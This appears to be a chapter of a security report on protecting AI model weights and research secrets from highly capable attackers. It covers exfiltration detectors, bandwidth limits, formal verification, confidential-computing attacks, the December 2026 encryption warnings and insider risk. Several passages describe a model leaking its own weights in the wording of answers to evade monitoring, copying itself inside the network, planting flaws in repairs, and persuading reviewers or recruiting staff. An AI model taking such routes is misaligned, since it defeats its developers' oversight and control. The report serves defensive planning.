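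A patient attacker can still do better. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one disagreement between servers in 41 to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, so an alarm that reacts to single tokens has trouble distinguishing an attack from noise. They tested the 2025 method as an alarm that goes off at the first token classed as dangerous. It missed their simpler attack completely and went off for nearly every honest stream of answers. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't said how to combine evidence over time, so this result applies to one way of using their method.

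Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence across many answers and keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long monitoring runs. Their detector caught every attacker who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seeds can tamper only where honest servers' outputs might also differ. On one model, the detector caught such an attacker at 0.026 bits per token after about 85 answers. On another, it failed to detect one at 0.030 bits per token in 250 answers.

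At 0.030 bits per token, a thief would need about 530 trillion tokens to smuggle out 2 terabytes. If OpenAI sends out 4 terabytes a day, or 2 trillion tokens, a thief who could hide data in every token and read them all would need about 260 days. Compressing the data 16-fold would cut this to 16 days. Even with that compression, a thief whose accounts received 1% of the answers would need more than four years. The check therefore works much better against a thief who has to open accounts than against a state that can also intercept the developer's outgoing traffic. The detector might also catch the attack after seeing more than 250 answers, but nobody has tested this.

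The check does little if the model itself is the attacker. If a model hides a message in the wording of an honest-looking answer, the trusted server will reproduce the answer and flag nothing. Rinberg and colleagues say their method doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. A model can't normally read its own weights, but one that had obtained the file and had pieces of it in its context window could leak them this way.

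### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't necessarily need its weights, because they can use distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Bandwidth limits aren't meant to stop those answers from leaving. A billion tokens of them take up about 2 gigabytes and would pass through the 3.1-megabit-per-second link in under an hour and a half, while the weights would take two months. Checking that the answers are genuine doesn't help either, since the copier wants genuine answers.

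Distilling a model gives the copier less than stealing its weights would. Brown and colleagues note that models made by querying a stronger one typically perform much worse than the original, and the copier still has to pay for training. If the gap stays large, a state may find distillation useful for catching up but still want the weights of a model that can do research its own models can't. Distillation matters more for the spread of hacking skill, because a copy that falls somewhat short of a slightly superhuman model could still hack as well as an expert.

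The best protection is to have no outside users. The draft SL5 standard excludes publicly accessible systems from the network and counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, partly because of distillation. It also suggests removing the model's written reasoning before answers leave the enclave, to save bandwidth. This would probably also make distillation harder, since the reasoning shows how the model reached an answer. A developer that sells access can only limit how much each customer receives and look for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting training data.

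### Ways around the cable

A limit on one cable also doesn't restrict other routes, the most obvious of which is a person carrying a drive. Someone who carries 2 terabytes out of the building in ten minutes moves data at 3.3 gigabytes a second, more than 8,000 times the limit in the example. The SL5 design can't eliminate this route, because large transfers between enclaves have to travel on drives. Encryption protects the data if a drive is lost or stolen, but not from someone who also has the key.

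Radio signals, power lines and other emissions carry data much more slowly, but if the weights are compressed 16-fold, a thief could steal them in two months at only about 24 kilobytes a second. Shielding should make this very hard. Small secrets are easier to steal, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens even at the 0.030 bits per token that escaped detection.

Isolation also does little against an attacker who doesn't want to take anything out. An attacker can misuse the developer's own computers entirely inside the network, as in the earlier example of a model that starts extra copies of itself. A saboteur who wants to alter the weights or poison the training data needs only a way in, and even an air-gapped network has one, because training data, software and hardware must be brought in from outside. Thiergart and colleagues concede that screening is not sufficient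 against sophisticated attackers.

Hiding a watermark in a model's weights may prevent some of the loss from a theft, because the owner can later prove where a stolen model came from. Brown and colleagues recommend this and found that it required few resources and was reasonably robust. A watermark could help in court against a company that sells a stolen model, but would hardly deter a state that uses one in secret.

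### What isolation costs researchers

AI researchers are used to changing a few lines of code and seeing the effect within minutes. The draft standard bans interactive programming inside weight enclaves, because all code must be tested and signed before it runs there. This ban is hardest on people who study a model's internal workings, because their experiments need direct access to the weights. Other experiments can run outside the enclaves with fewer checks. But anyone who enters a red zone has to leave phones, cameras and microphones behind, and can't join video calls while inside.

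The bandwidth limit also rules out the common practice of training one large model across several sites, which regularly exchange updates that can be as large as the weights. A link that takes two months to carry the weights would take about as long to carry each update of that size. Thiergart and colleagues mention sending updates once a day on drives as a speculative alternative for some kinds of training, and say that training across several sites may be infeasible. A developer would then have to fit each training run into one data centre, which requires more power and land in one place and gives an attacker a single target.

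Automated research could also exceed the limit. If each of 30,000 agents wrote an assumed 50 tokens a second around the clock, they would produce about 260 gigabytes a day, nearly eight times what the 3.1-megabit link can carry. The developer would have to keep most of this text inside the enclave. The draft proposes sending out only summaries, or general plans for experiments that weaker models then carry out. Research might not slow much, but the people outside would see only a small part of what the agents wrote, and would have to move their monitoring into the enclave.

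Thiergart and colleagues leave the bandwidth limit open, because it depends on the size of the model and on the attackers the developer expects. In the examples above, the limit for 16-fold compression and two years is nearly 200 times lower than the limit for no compression and two months. They also haven't settled how much shielding the racks need, or how to keep links between sites running when an encryption device fails and blocks all traffic, as it is meant to.

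Another open question is whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A shared building is cheaper, but it can also mean shared power, cooling and fire protection, which an attacker might use to reach or disturb the enclave. If a separate room proves insufficient, the developer has to put up another building, which takes much longer than the day needed to lower a bandwidth limit that was too high.

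## Software, hardware and encryption without exploitable flaws

Even a weight enclave with a tight limit on outgoing data relies on a program to control which code can run inside, a chip to enforce the limit at the boundary, and encryption to protect the drives that staff carry between enclaves. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these may bypass the isolation entirely.

Most organisations repair the flaws they know about, watch their networks for intruders and respond when they catch one. This works as long as new flaws are slow and expensive to find. An attacker with only a few zero-days uses them sparingly, because each use may reveal the flaw to the defender. Most victims therefore face attacks on known flaws, which they can stop by installing updates promptly. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and the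 attack programs written for them. The flaws stayed usable for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of a given stock within a year, so a good zero-day was worth saving for an important target.

A slightly superhuman attacker has less reason to save one, since it can find another. Suppose attackers find two usable flaws a year in a developer's systems, and each stays open for three months. On average 0.5 flaws are open at any time, and if the discoveries come at random, there is a 39% chance that at least one is open at a given moment. If the attackers find ten a year, the chance is 92%. To bring it back to 39%, the developer would have to close each flaw within about 18 days, including flaws that nobody on its side knows about. (The figures are invented.)

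Detection also loses some of its value, because tools that look for traces of known attacks miss new ones. Tools that look for unusual behaviour can still catch an intruder after entry, but people then have to react before the intruder takes the data.

### Counting flaws

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker finds each with probability p in the period that matters. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that the attacker finds none is

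(1 − p)^N.

| Flaws in the system | Chance that none is found if p = 1% | Chance that none is found if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% |

With 50 flaws, a developer that was fairly safe from the weaker attacker is almost certain to lose to the stronger one. With three flaws, the same improvement in the attacker makes much less difference. The developer can't control p, so it has to reduce N. Nobody knows N for a real system, but it tends to grow with the amount of code, so the practical way to reduce it is to shrink the trusted computing base. Even a few flaws are too many against a much better attacker, since at p = 50%, three flaws leave a 12.5% chance of safety.

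Unlike the flaws in the model, real flaws are not independent. If all 50 are variants of one mistake, an attacker will find either all of them or none, and the chance of safety at p = 5% is closer to 95% than to 8%. The model also ignores that some flaws are much easier to find than others and that repairs sometimes introduce new ones. An attacker may also need a flaw in each of several layers. With two independent layers of 50 flaws each, the stronger attacker gets through both 85% of the time. With three flaws in each layer, it succeeds only 2% of the time. Extra layers therefore help much more when each is small enough to have few flaws. These calculations do not cover employees who let an attacker in.

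### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification can eliminate the kinds of flaw it covers. Programmers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do. They then write a proof that the code meets the specification in every possible case, not only the cases someone thought to test. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, reports that the proof for the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including building the tools. Each line of code therefore took about 23 lines of proof and, at 2,000 hours a year, 4.6 hours of work. The proof rules out whole classes of mistake that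 attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

The Linux kernel has around 40 million lines. At the rate of seL4's proof, a proof for Linux would take about 92,000 person-years, and probably more, because large programs have more parts that affect one another. seL4 is small because it leaves files, networking and most device control to ordinary programs, and only keeps those programs isolated from one another.

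DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. At the start, the programme's red team, specialists hired to attack the systems, could easily take over its aircraft. After other teams rebuilt a small quadcopter's software with verified parts, the red team could not break in, even with the source code. A later trial used an uncrewed version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. The red team started with full control of one compartment of the on-board computer, where camera software ran on ordinary Linux. It could crash that compartment but could not get out of it or interfere with the flight controls.

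Much of the helicopter's software was unverified, but the verified kernel kept a compromised part from damaging the rest. A developer could build an enclave for model weights the same way, with a verified kernel and a verified program guarding the boundary, while ordinary training code runs in compartments. But the training code has to read the weights, so an attacker who took it over could also read them and misuse them inside the enclave. The proofs would only help keep the attacker from getting the weights out.

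The red team was human and worked for a few weeks, so the trials don't show how a slightly superhuman attacker would have done. More importantly, a proof, like a physical limit on bandwidth, holds regardless of the attacker's skill. If no input makes the kernel write to the wrong place, a better attacker can't find such an input.

### What a proof leaves open

An attacker facing code that has been proven correct will look for a false assumption behind the proof. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs in three verified systems, located in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the proven parts. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

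A wrong or incomplete specification is the hardest of these to notice, because the proof still passes. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, although other researchers had proved its key exchange secure. The proof did not cover when a device should start using a key, so the attack did not contradict it. An enclave's specification could have a similar gap. For example, it might define which programs can read the weights but not limit what those programs can write to an outgoing drive.

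The proof of seL4 also assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in how processors save time by executing instructions early. The flaws let one program obtain another's secret data even when the software kept the two apart correctly. Proofs about software usually leave out such side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or other physical effects. A developer could verify simpler chips, but training needs AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips made, and a developer that buys them can't inspect the whole design.

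### What AI has done to the cost

Formal verification has stayed rare mainly because few people can do it and the work is slow. AI models are quickly changing that. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code and a proof that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the reasoning. On Dafny tasks that required only a proof, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

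Most of these programs are short, and people had already written the specifications, so the results don't show how much work a new verified kernel would take. Larger examples have followed. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reported that Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

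Proofs also partly address the risk that a model repairing the developer's defences will deliberately leave a flaw behind. A reviewer may overlook such a flaw, but a correct proof checker will reject a false proof however clever the model that wrote it. The developer therefore has to trust the checker and the specification rather than the proof's author. The checker can be small, and people should write the specification or at least understand it line by line, because a model that also wrote the specification could leave a gap in it.

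Repair has become cheaper too. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with human researchers reviewing each one. This review is now likely to be the slowest step, because a bad repair can break a working system.

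### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model. With confidential computing, the hardware keeps the data encrypted in memory or isolated from the rest of the machine, and decrypts it only inside the chip. Before releasing a key, the developer's key server requires an attestation, a signed statement identifying the machine's hardware and the software it is running. If everything works, even the machine's administrator can't read the weights.

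RAND recommended the technique in 2024. It greatly reduces N by removing the main operating system and the cloud company's staff from the trusted computing base. The chip, its built-in software and the maker's signing keys are still part of that base.

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on this protection: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for the other two cost under $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look like a protected one, and the developer's server will send it the key that decrypts the weights. TEE.fail worked against current Intel and AMD servers and also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.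 Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products withstand physical attacks of this kind.

Attacks don't always require physical access. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious operator interfere with protected programs using only software. AMD supplied a fix.

A slightly superhuman AI can't install a device in a server, but it might persuade or pay a technician to do so. Confidential computing is therefore a useful second barrier in a building the developer guards itself, where it mostly has to stop software attacks. It is much weaker in a rented data centre, where the people it is supposed to keep out have physical access to the machines.

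### The encryption warning of December 2026

Attestation, signed code and encrypted links depend on sound mathematics. In late 2026, AI gave governments reason to doubt the mathematics behind some of the encryption in use.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both are post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

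The attack is far from practical. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, as saying that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to work against even the weakest versions of the standards. Anthropic nevertheless said it was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

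The second event was a warning on 2 December from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The agency told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. According to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the agency called this, together with existing worries about quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

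In a joint statement issued the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed the disclosures but judged, after consulting the companies, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They still wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call in a separate statement. They urged organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which include the two that Anthropic's paper had just examined. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal", but he could not give all the details yet.

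Officials said the warning was not about Anthropic's papers, although some early coverage, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), had linked the two. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery, according to the Hindustan Times article *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms currently in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

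Press reports suggest that the NSA was more worried than the joint statement implied. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises accounts in the New York Times and the Financial Times that, before issuing the public warning, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Further work was to continue only in a small, separate team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied this.

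The public therefore knows that a valid discovery exists, but not who made it, which algorithms it affects or how much easier it makes an attack. It probably concerns public-key methods, which let two parties agree on a secret key over an open line or let anyone check a signature, because the recommended remedy is to adopt post-quantum standards. Those standards replace public-key methods but not ciphers such as AES, for which both sides already share a key. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, who suggested that the discovery might be a faster way for ordinary computers to solve one of the two problems on which most of today's public-key encryption rests. His suggestion is a guess, though it is consistent with the recommended remedy.

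Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This carries limited weight while the details are secret, but it is compatible with what the officials said. The best known general attack on a common 256-bit elliptic-curve system takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on ordinary computers. If a discovery cut this to 2¹⁰⁰, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years, so nobody would be in immediate danger. If a second discovery then cut it to 2⁸⁰, the same machine would finish in two weeks. A government that expects AI models to keep making such discoveries has good reason to act before the second one.

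### What this means for encrypted weights

A failure of public-key methods would affect a developer's uses of encryption in different ways.

| Use | What it usually rests on | If public-key methods failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on an encrypted drive | A shared secret key | Still safe, unless the key itself travelled under a public-key method |
| Weights sent between sites | A public-key method to agree on a shared key | Anyone who recorded the traffic could read it |
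| Signed code and built-in chip software | Public-key signatures | An attacker could pass off other code as approved |
| Attestation in confidential computing | Public-key signatures | An ordinary computer could pose as a protected one |

The usual reason to upgrade encryption quickly is that adversaries can record traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA warned that they are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". This is a serious threat to state secrets, but model weights lose value faster. A thief who recorded a transfer of weights in 2026 and could read it only in 2031 would get a five-year-old model, which open models would probably have overtaken long before. If the wait were only a few months, the loss would be as bad as any other theft of weights.

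Forged signatures would probably do more harm. An enclave that runs only signed code would accept an attacker's code if it carried a forged signature, and a key server would release the weights to a machine with a forged attestation. This would achieve the same result as the physical attacks of 2025, without physical access to a server. Forgery doesn't work retroactively, so a developer that replaces its signature methods in time is safe. But the method is often built into the hardware. The NSA warned that the algorithms behind such built-in checks "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists quantum-resistant hardware protections among the agency's requests, along with plans to replace hardware where necessary. A developer that buys servers for a secure site without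 checking that they have such protections may have to replace them.

The draft SL5 standard puts two encryption devices on each link between sites, but if both use the same algorithm, a mathematical discovery that breaks it defeats both. Cryptographers therefore recommend hybrid schemes, which combine methods based on different mathematical problems so that an attacker has to solve all of them. According to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT gave this advice after reviewing Anthropic's papers. In the same article, Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned that halting the move to post-quantum cryptography would leave companies on older methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break. Developers also need to be able to replace an algorithm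 quickly, because neither the old methods nor the new ones have been proven unbreakable.

A slightly superhuman attacker, by definition, can't break encryption whose mathematics is sound, but the events of December make it harder to say which mathematics is sound. If an encryption algorithm fails, a design that also keeps the weights behind a physical limit loses only one of its protections, while a design that stores encrypted weights on machines the developer doesn't control may lose all of them.

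### Whether AI favours attack or defence

People who expect AI to favour defenders argue that a software maker has the source code, can search it for flaws before release, and needs to repair each flaw only once for all users. Attackers often have to work without the source. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, a defender with a good enough AI model can find and fix them all. In the flaw-count model, removing 45 of 50 flaws raises the defender's chance of being safe against the stronger attacker from 8% to 77%.

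Finding and repairing flaws protects defenders more when attackers would have found the same ones. When outsiders rediscovered only 5.7% of a stock of flaws in a year, most repairs fixed flaws that weren't in the attackers' own collection. Two AI models trained on similar data may overlap far more, so that a defender's repairs also remove flaws that attackers were going to find. But an attacker with a larger budget or an unusual model would still find some that the defender missed. Defenders, unlike attackers, can also rewrite code so that a whole class of flaw can't occur. As Google moved new Android code to languages that prevent memory errors, the share of Android's security flaws caused by such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

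The argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw. A company that updates 99% of its 1,000 machines still has ten vulnerable ones. Each published repair also helps attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. Ablon and Bogart found that people typically took 22 days to build a working attack once they had a flaw. If a model does this in hours, an organisation that updates monthly is exposed for most of the month. Some equipment never gets an update, and for systems that operators can't repair at once, the NSA could recommend only isolation and monitoring. AI also adds new flaws through the code it writes.

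Both arguments are right, but about different systems. Hospitals, small firms and old industrial equipment will probably be worse off for years, because finding flaws will get easier before replacing machines does. An AI developer is in a better position because it can choose what runs in a weight enclave, discard most of the usual software and require proofs for the rest. Its main weakness is the code it doesn't own, especially the drivers and built-in software of its AI chips. Every enclave needs that chip software, and only the chip's maker can fix it.

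## Employees, suppliers and research secrets

The engineers who can repair a chip's software could also add a flaw to it. A spy might bribe, threaten or trick one of them, or one of the developer's employees who is allowed to handle the weights. Patches and proofs of correctness don't stop people from misusing access they are supposed to have, so attackers have more reason to target people as the software becomes harder to break. A slightly superhuman model would give attackers more ways to do this, though it is unclear how much more often they would succeed.

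### Deception, impersonation and recruitment

To fool a particular engineer, an attacker must learn what she is working on, whom she trusts and how those people write. This takes human attackers so long that they do it only for valuable targets, but a model could do it for every employee at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers are used to openness and may answer a technical question that seems to come from professional interest. People who work from home also have fewer chances to ask a colleague whether he really sent an email.

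A model can also pose as a colleague or help someone apply for a job under a false identity. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". A model could get a human impostor through remote interviews and written tests, though it can't itself turn up for work at a guarded building.

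Recruitment takes patience, which is easy for a model. In the best-known public case of this kind, a contributor calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz Utils, a small compression tool included in many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. He did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer found it only because logins had become half a second slower. A model could maintain hundreds of such identities at once.

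The AI could also take more risks when recruiting employees. A human recruiter may go to prison if one target reports him, but a model using a fake account would lose only the account. If it approached 2,000 employees and each had a 0.1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agreed would be 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). However, some of the employees would almost certainly report the approach, and the developer could then warn everyone.

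### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, since revised) compares AI with expert human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions compared with a chat about something unrelated.

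| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, which narrowed its lead but didn't eliminate it. The lead seems to come from volume, since the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

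In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This is weak evidence that an AI could corrupt vetted staff. Giving up to £1 to a well-known charity is legal and admirable, while leaking secrets can mean prison and betraying one's colleagues. Even with the charity, the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effects of repeated conversations might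 last longer, but the study didn't test them. A model posing as a human recruiter would also have to write at human speed and length, which would remove the advantage the study measured.

The results are more relevant to the danger that the protected model, itself a potential insider, could convince a reviewer that a harmful change is safe. This is much closer to changing an opinion in a short chat than making an employee disloyal would be, and the model talks to employees openly as an AI and can write at any length. In the experiments, the number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false. An engineer can check claims about code, and AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew the topic well, but it was still 5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less.

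### How many insiders to expect

If each person with access has a probability p of working for an attacker, and these probabilities are independent, the chance of at least one insider among N people is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

At a rate of 1%, this is 87% for 200 people and 63% for 100.

| People with access | At least one insider, rate 0.5% | At least one insider, rate 1% | At least two insiders, rate 1% |
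|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% | 60% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 2% |

In his forecast for AI 2027, Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the people with access to the leading American company's most valuable recent research were leaking it to the other side, as spies or under coercion. He expected the share to peak at 1% in 2026, or 20 of the roughly 2,000 people who would have access that year. He expected the company to cut access to 200 people in 2027 and to about 100 by the end of that year.

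Dean based the 0.5% on the number of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. That figure could be too low for an AI company because it counts only identified spies, or too high because several of them sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Dean also relied on a poll at a security workshop, which suggested that one spy or coerced person among 200 closely watched employees was plausible. No public data exist on the rate at AI companies today.

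The formula also leaves out how attackers respond. If a foreign service put the same effort into half as many people and so doubled its rate to 2%, the chance of at least one insider among 100 would return to 87%. Dean expects the last spy to lose access when the company goes from 200 people to 100. If the company chose the 100 at random, that spy would have a 50% chance of keeping access, so the forecast depends on the company picking out the right people to remove.

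### Limiting what one person can do

Even with 20 people, the chance of an insider is 18%, so a developer also has to limit what a single insider can do. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. It also requires that staff who enter the most secure areas without an escort are never alone with the equipment (two-person integrity).

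How much this helps depends on who chooses the second person. If an insider can choose, the attacker needs two insiders. If each person has a 1% chance of being one, a group of 200 has a 60% chance of containing at least two. If the system picks the second person at random, about 99 requests in 100 go to an honest colleague who may report them. Honest colleagues can also be careless. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports prosecutors' claim in 2024 about a Google engineer who later went on trial for stealing AI secrets. They said a fellow employee had scanned the engineer's badge three times to make it look as if he was at work.

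An administrator who can grant access, change the rules and delete the records could bypass the two-person rule alone, so a developer has to divide those powers among several people. Threshold cryptography, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as a defence against attacks through software suppliers, can help. It splits a key so that, for example, three of five holders have to take part before anyone can use it. If 1% of holders would betray a key, the chance of betrayal is one in 100 with a single holder and about one in 100,000 when three of five have to take part.

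These figures assume that people act independently. A slightly superhuman model could reduce that independence without recruiting anyone. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful requests. If they judge separately, 4% get through, but up to 20% could get through if both rely on the same persuasive explanation from a model. Each reviewer needs a way to check requests without relying on the model, and approvals have to depend on physical keys or in-person meetings instead of a familiar voice or face on a screen.

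Limiting access also has drawbacks. Researchers often get ideas from work outside their own project, and if only 100 people at a company know its methods, fewer people can notice mistakes. Dean expects automated research to make such tight limits possible, but the developer would then have to trust its models, rather than its employees, with that work.

### Vetting and its legal limits

Halving the rate of insiders helps as much as halving the number of people. Vetting 200 people well enough to bring the rate from 1% to 0.5% would lower the chance of at least one insider from 87% to 63%.

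Governments screen staff through security clearances. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two similar options for companies under the draft SL5 standard. A formal partnership with the government gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The alternative is an industry scheme with five levels of sensitivity. At the highest levels, the company interviews staff and questions their references. It repeats the checks every 13 months at the top level and every 18 months at the bottom. If a spy recruits someone at a random moment between two top-level checks, the next check is six and a half months away on average, so continuous monitoring has to cover that time.

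The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* does not settle whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, or how to vet non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Many researchers at American AI companies come from abroad, and a developer that excluded them would lose some of its best people. The last legal question is how closely a company may monitor staff in states with strict rules. The Task Force names California's laws on privacy and background checks and an Illinois law on biometric data. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the California laws apply to the people who most need vetting.

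### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the complaint, as summarised in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no permission to enter. Staff found it on 30 September, about two days after investigators think he put it there, and security staff allegedly found a similar device in his bag on 5 October. When the article appeared, no court had ruled on the allegations, and the authorities had not established that any foreign government was involved or received a recording.

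According to a court filing cited in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool, built to help employees find documents, to find out which executives would meet Saudi ministers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn more generally that an AI tool with broad access may show users information from projects they have no permission to see.

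Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that they weren't surprised by the recorder. According to five people familiar with the company's practices, some staff had complained for years that too much information was open to everyone. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly. The security company Hacktron AI says that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached this repository. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights or critical details of its models.

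### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The recorder could have captured algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, but not the model's weights. In their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against such insights, in the nine categories RAND used for weights. They took 38 vectors from RAND's list and added six that matter because people can pass on an insight in words or pictures. The additions include former employees, conversations that draw out information, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

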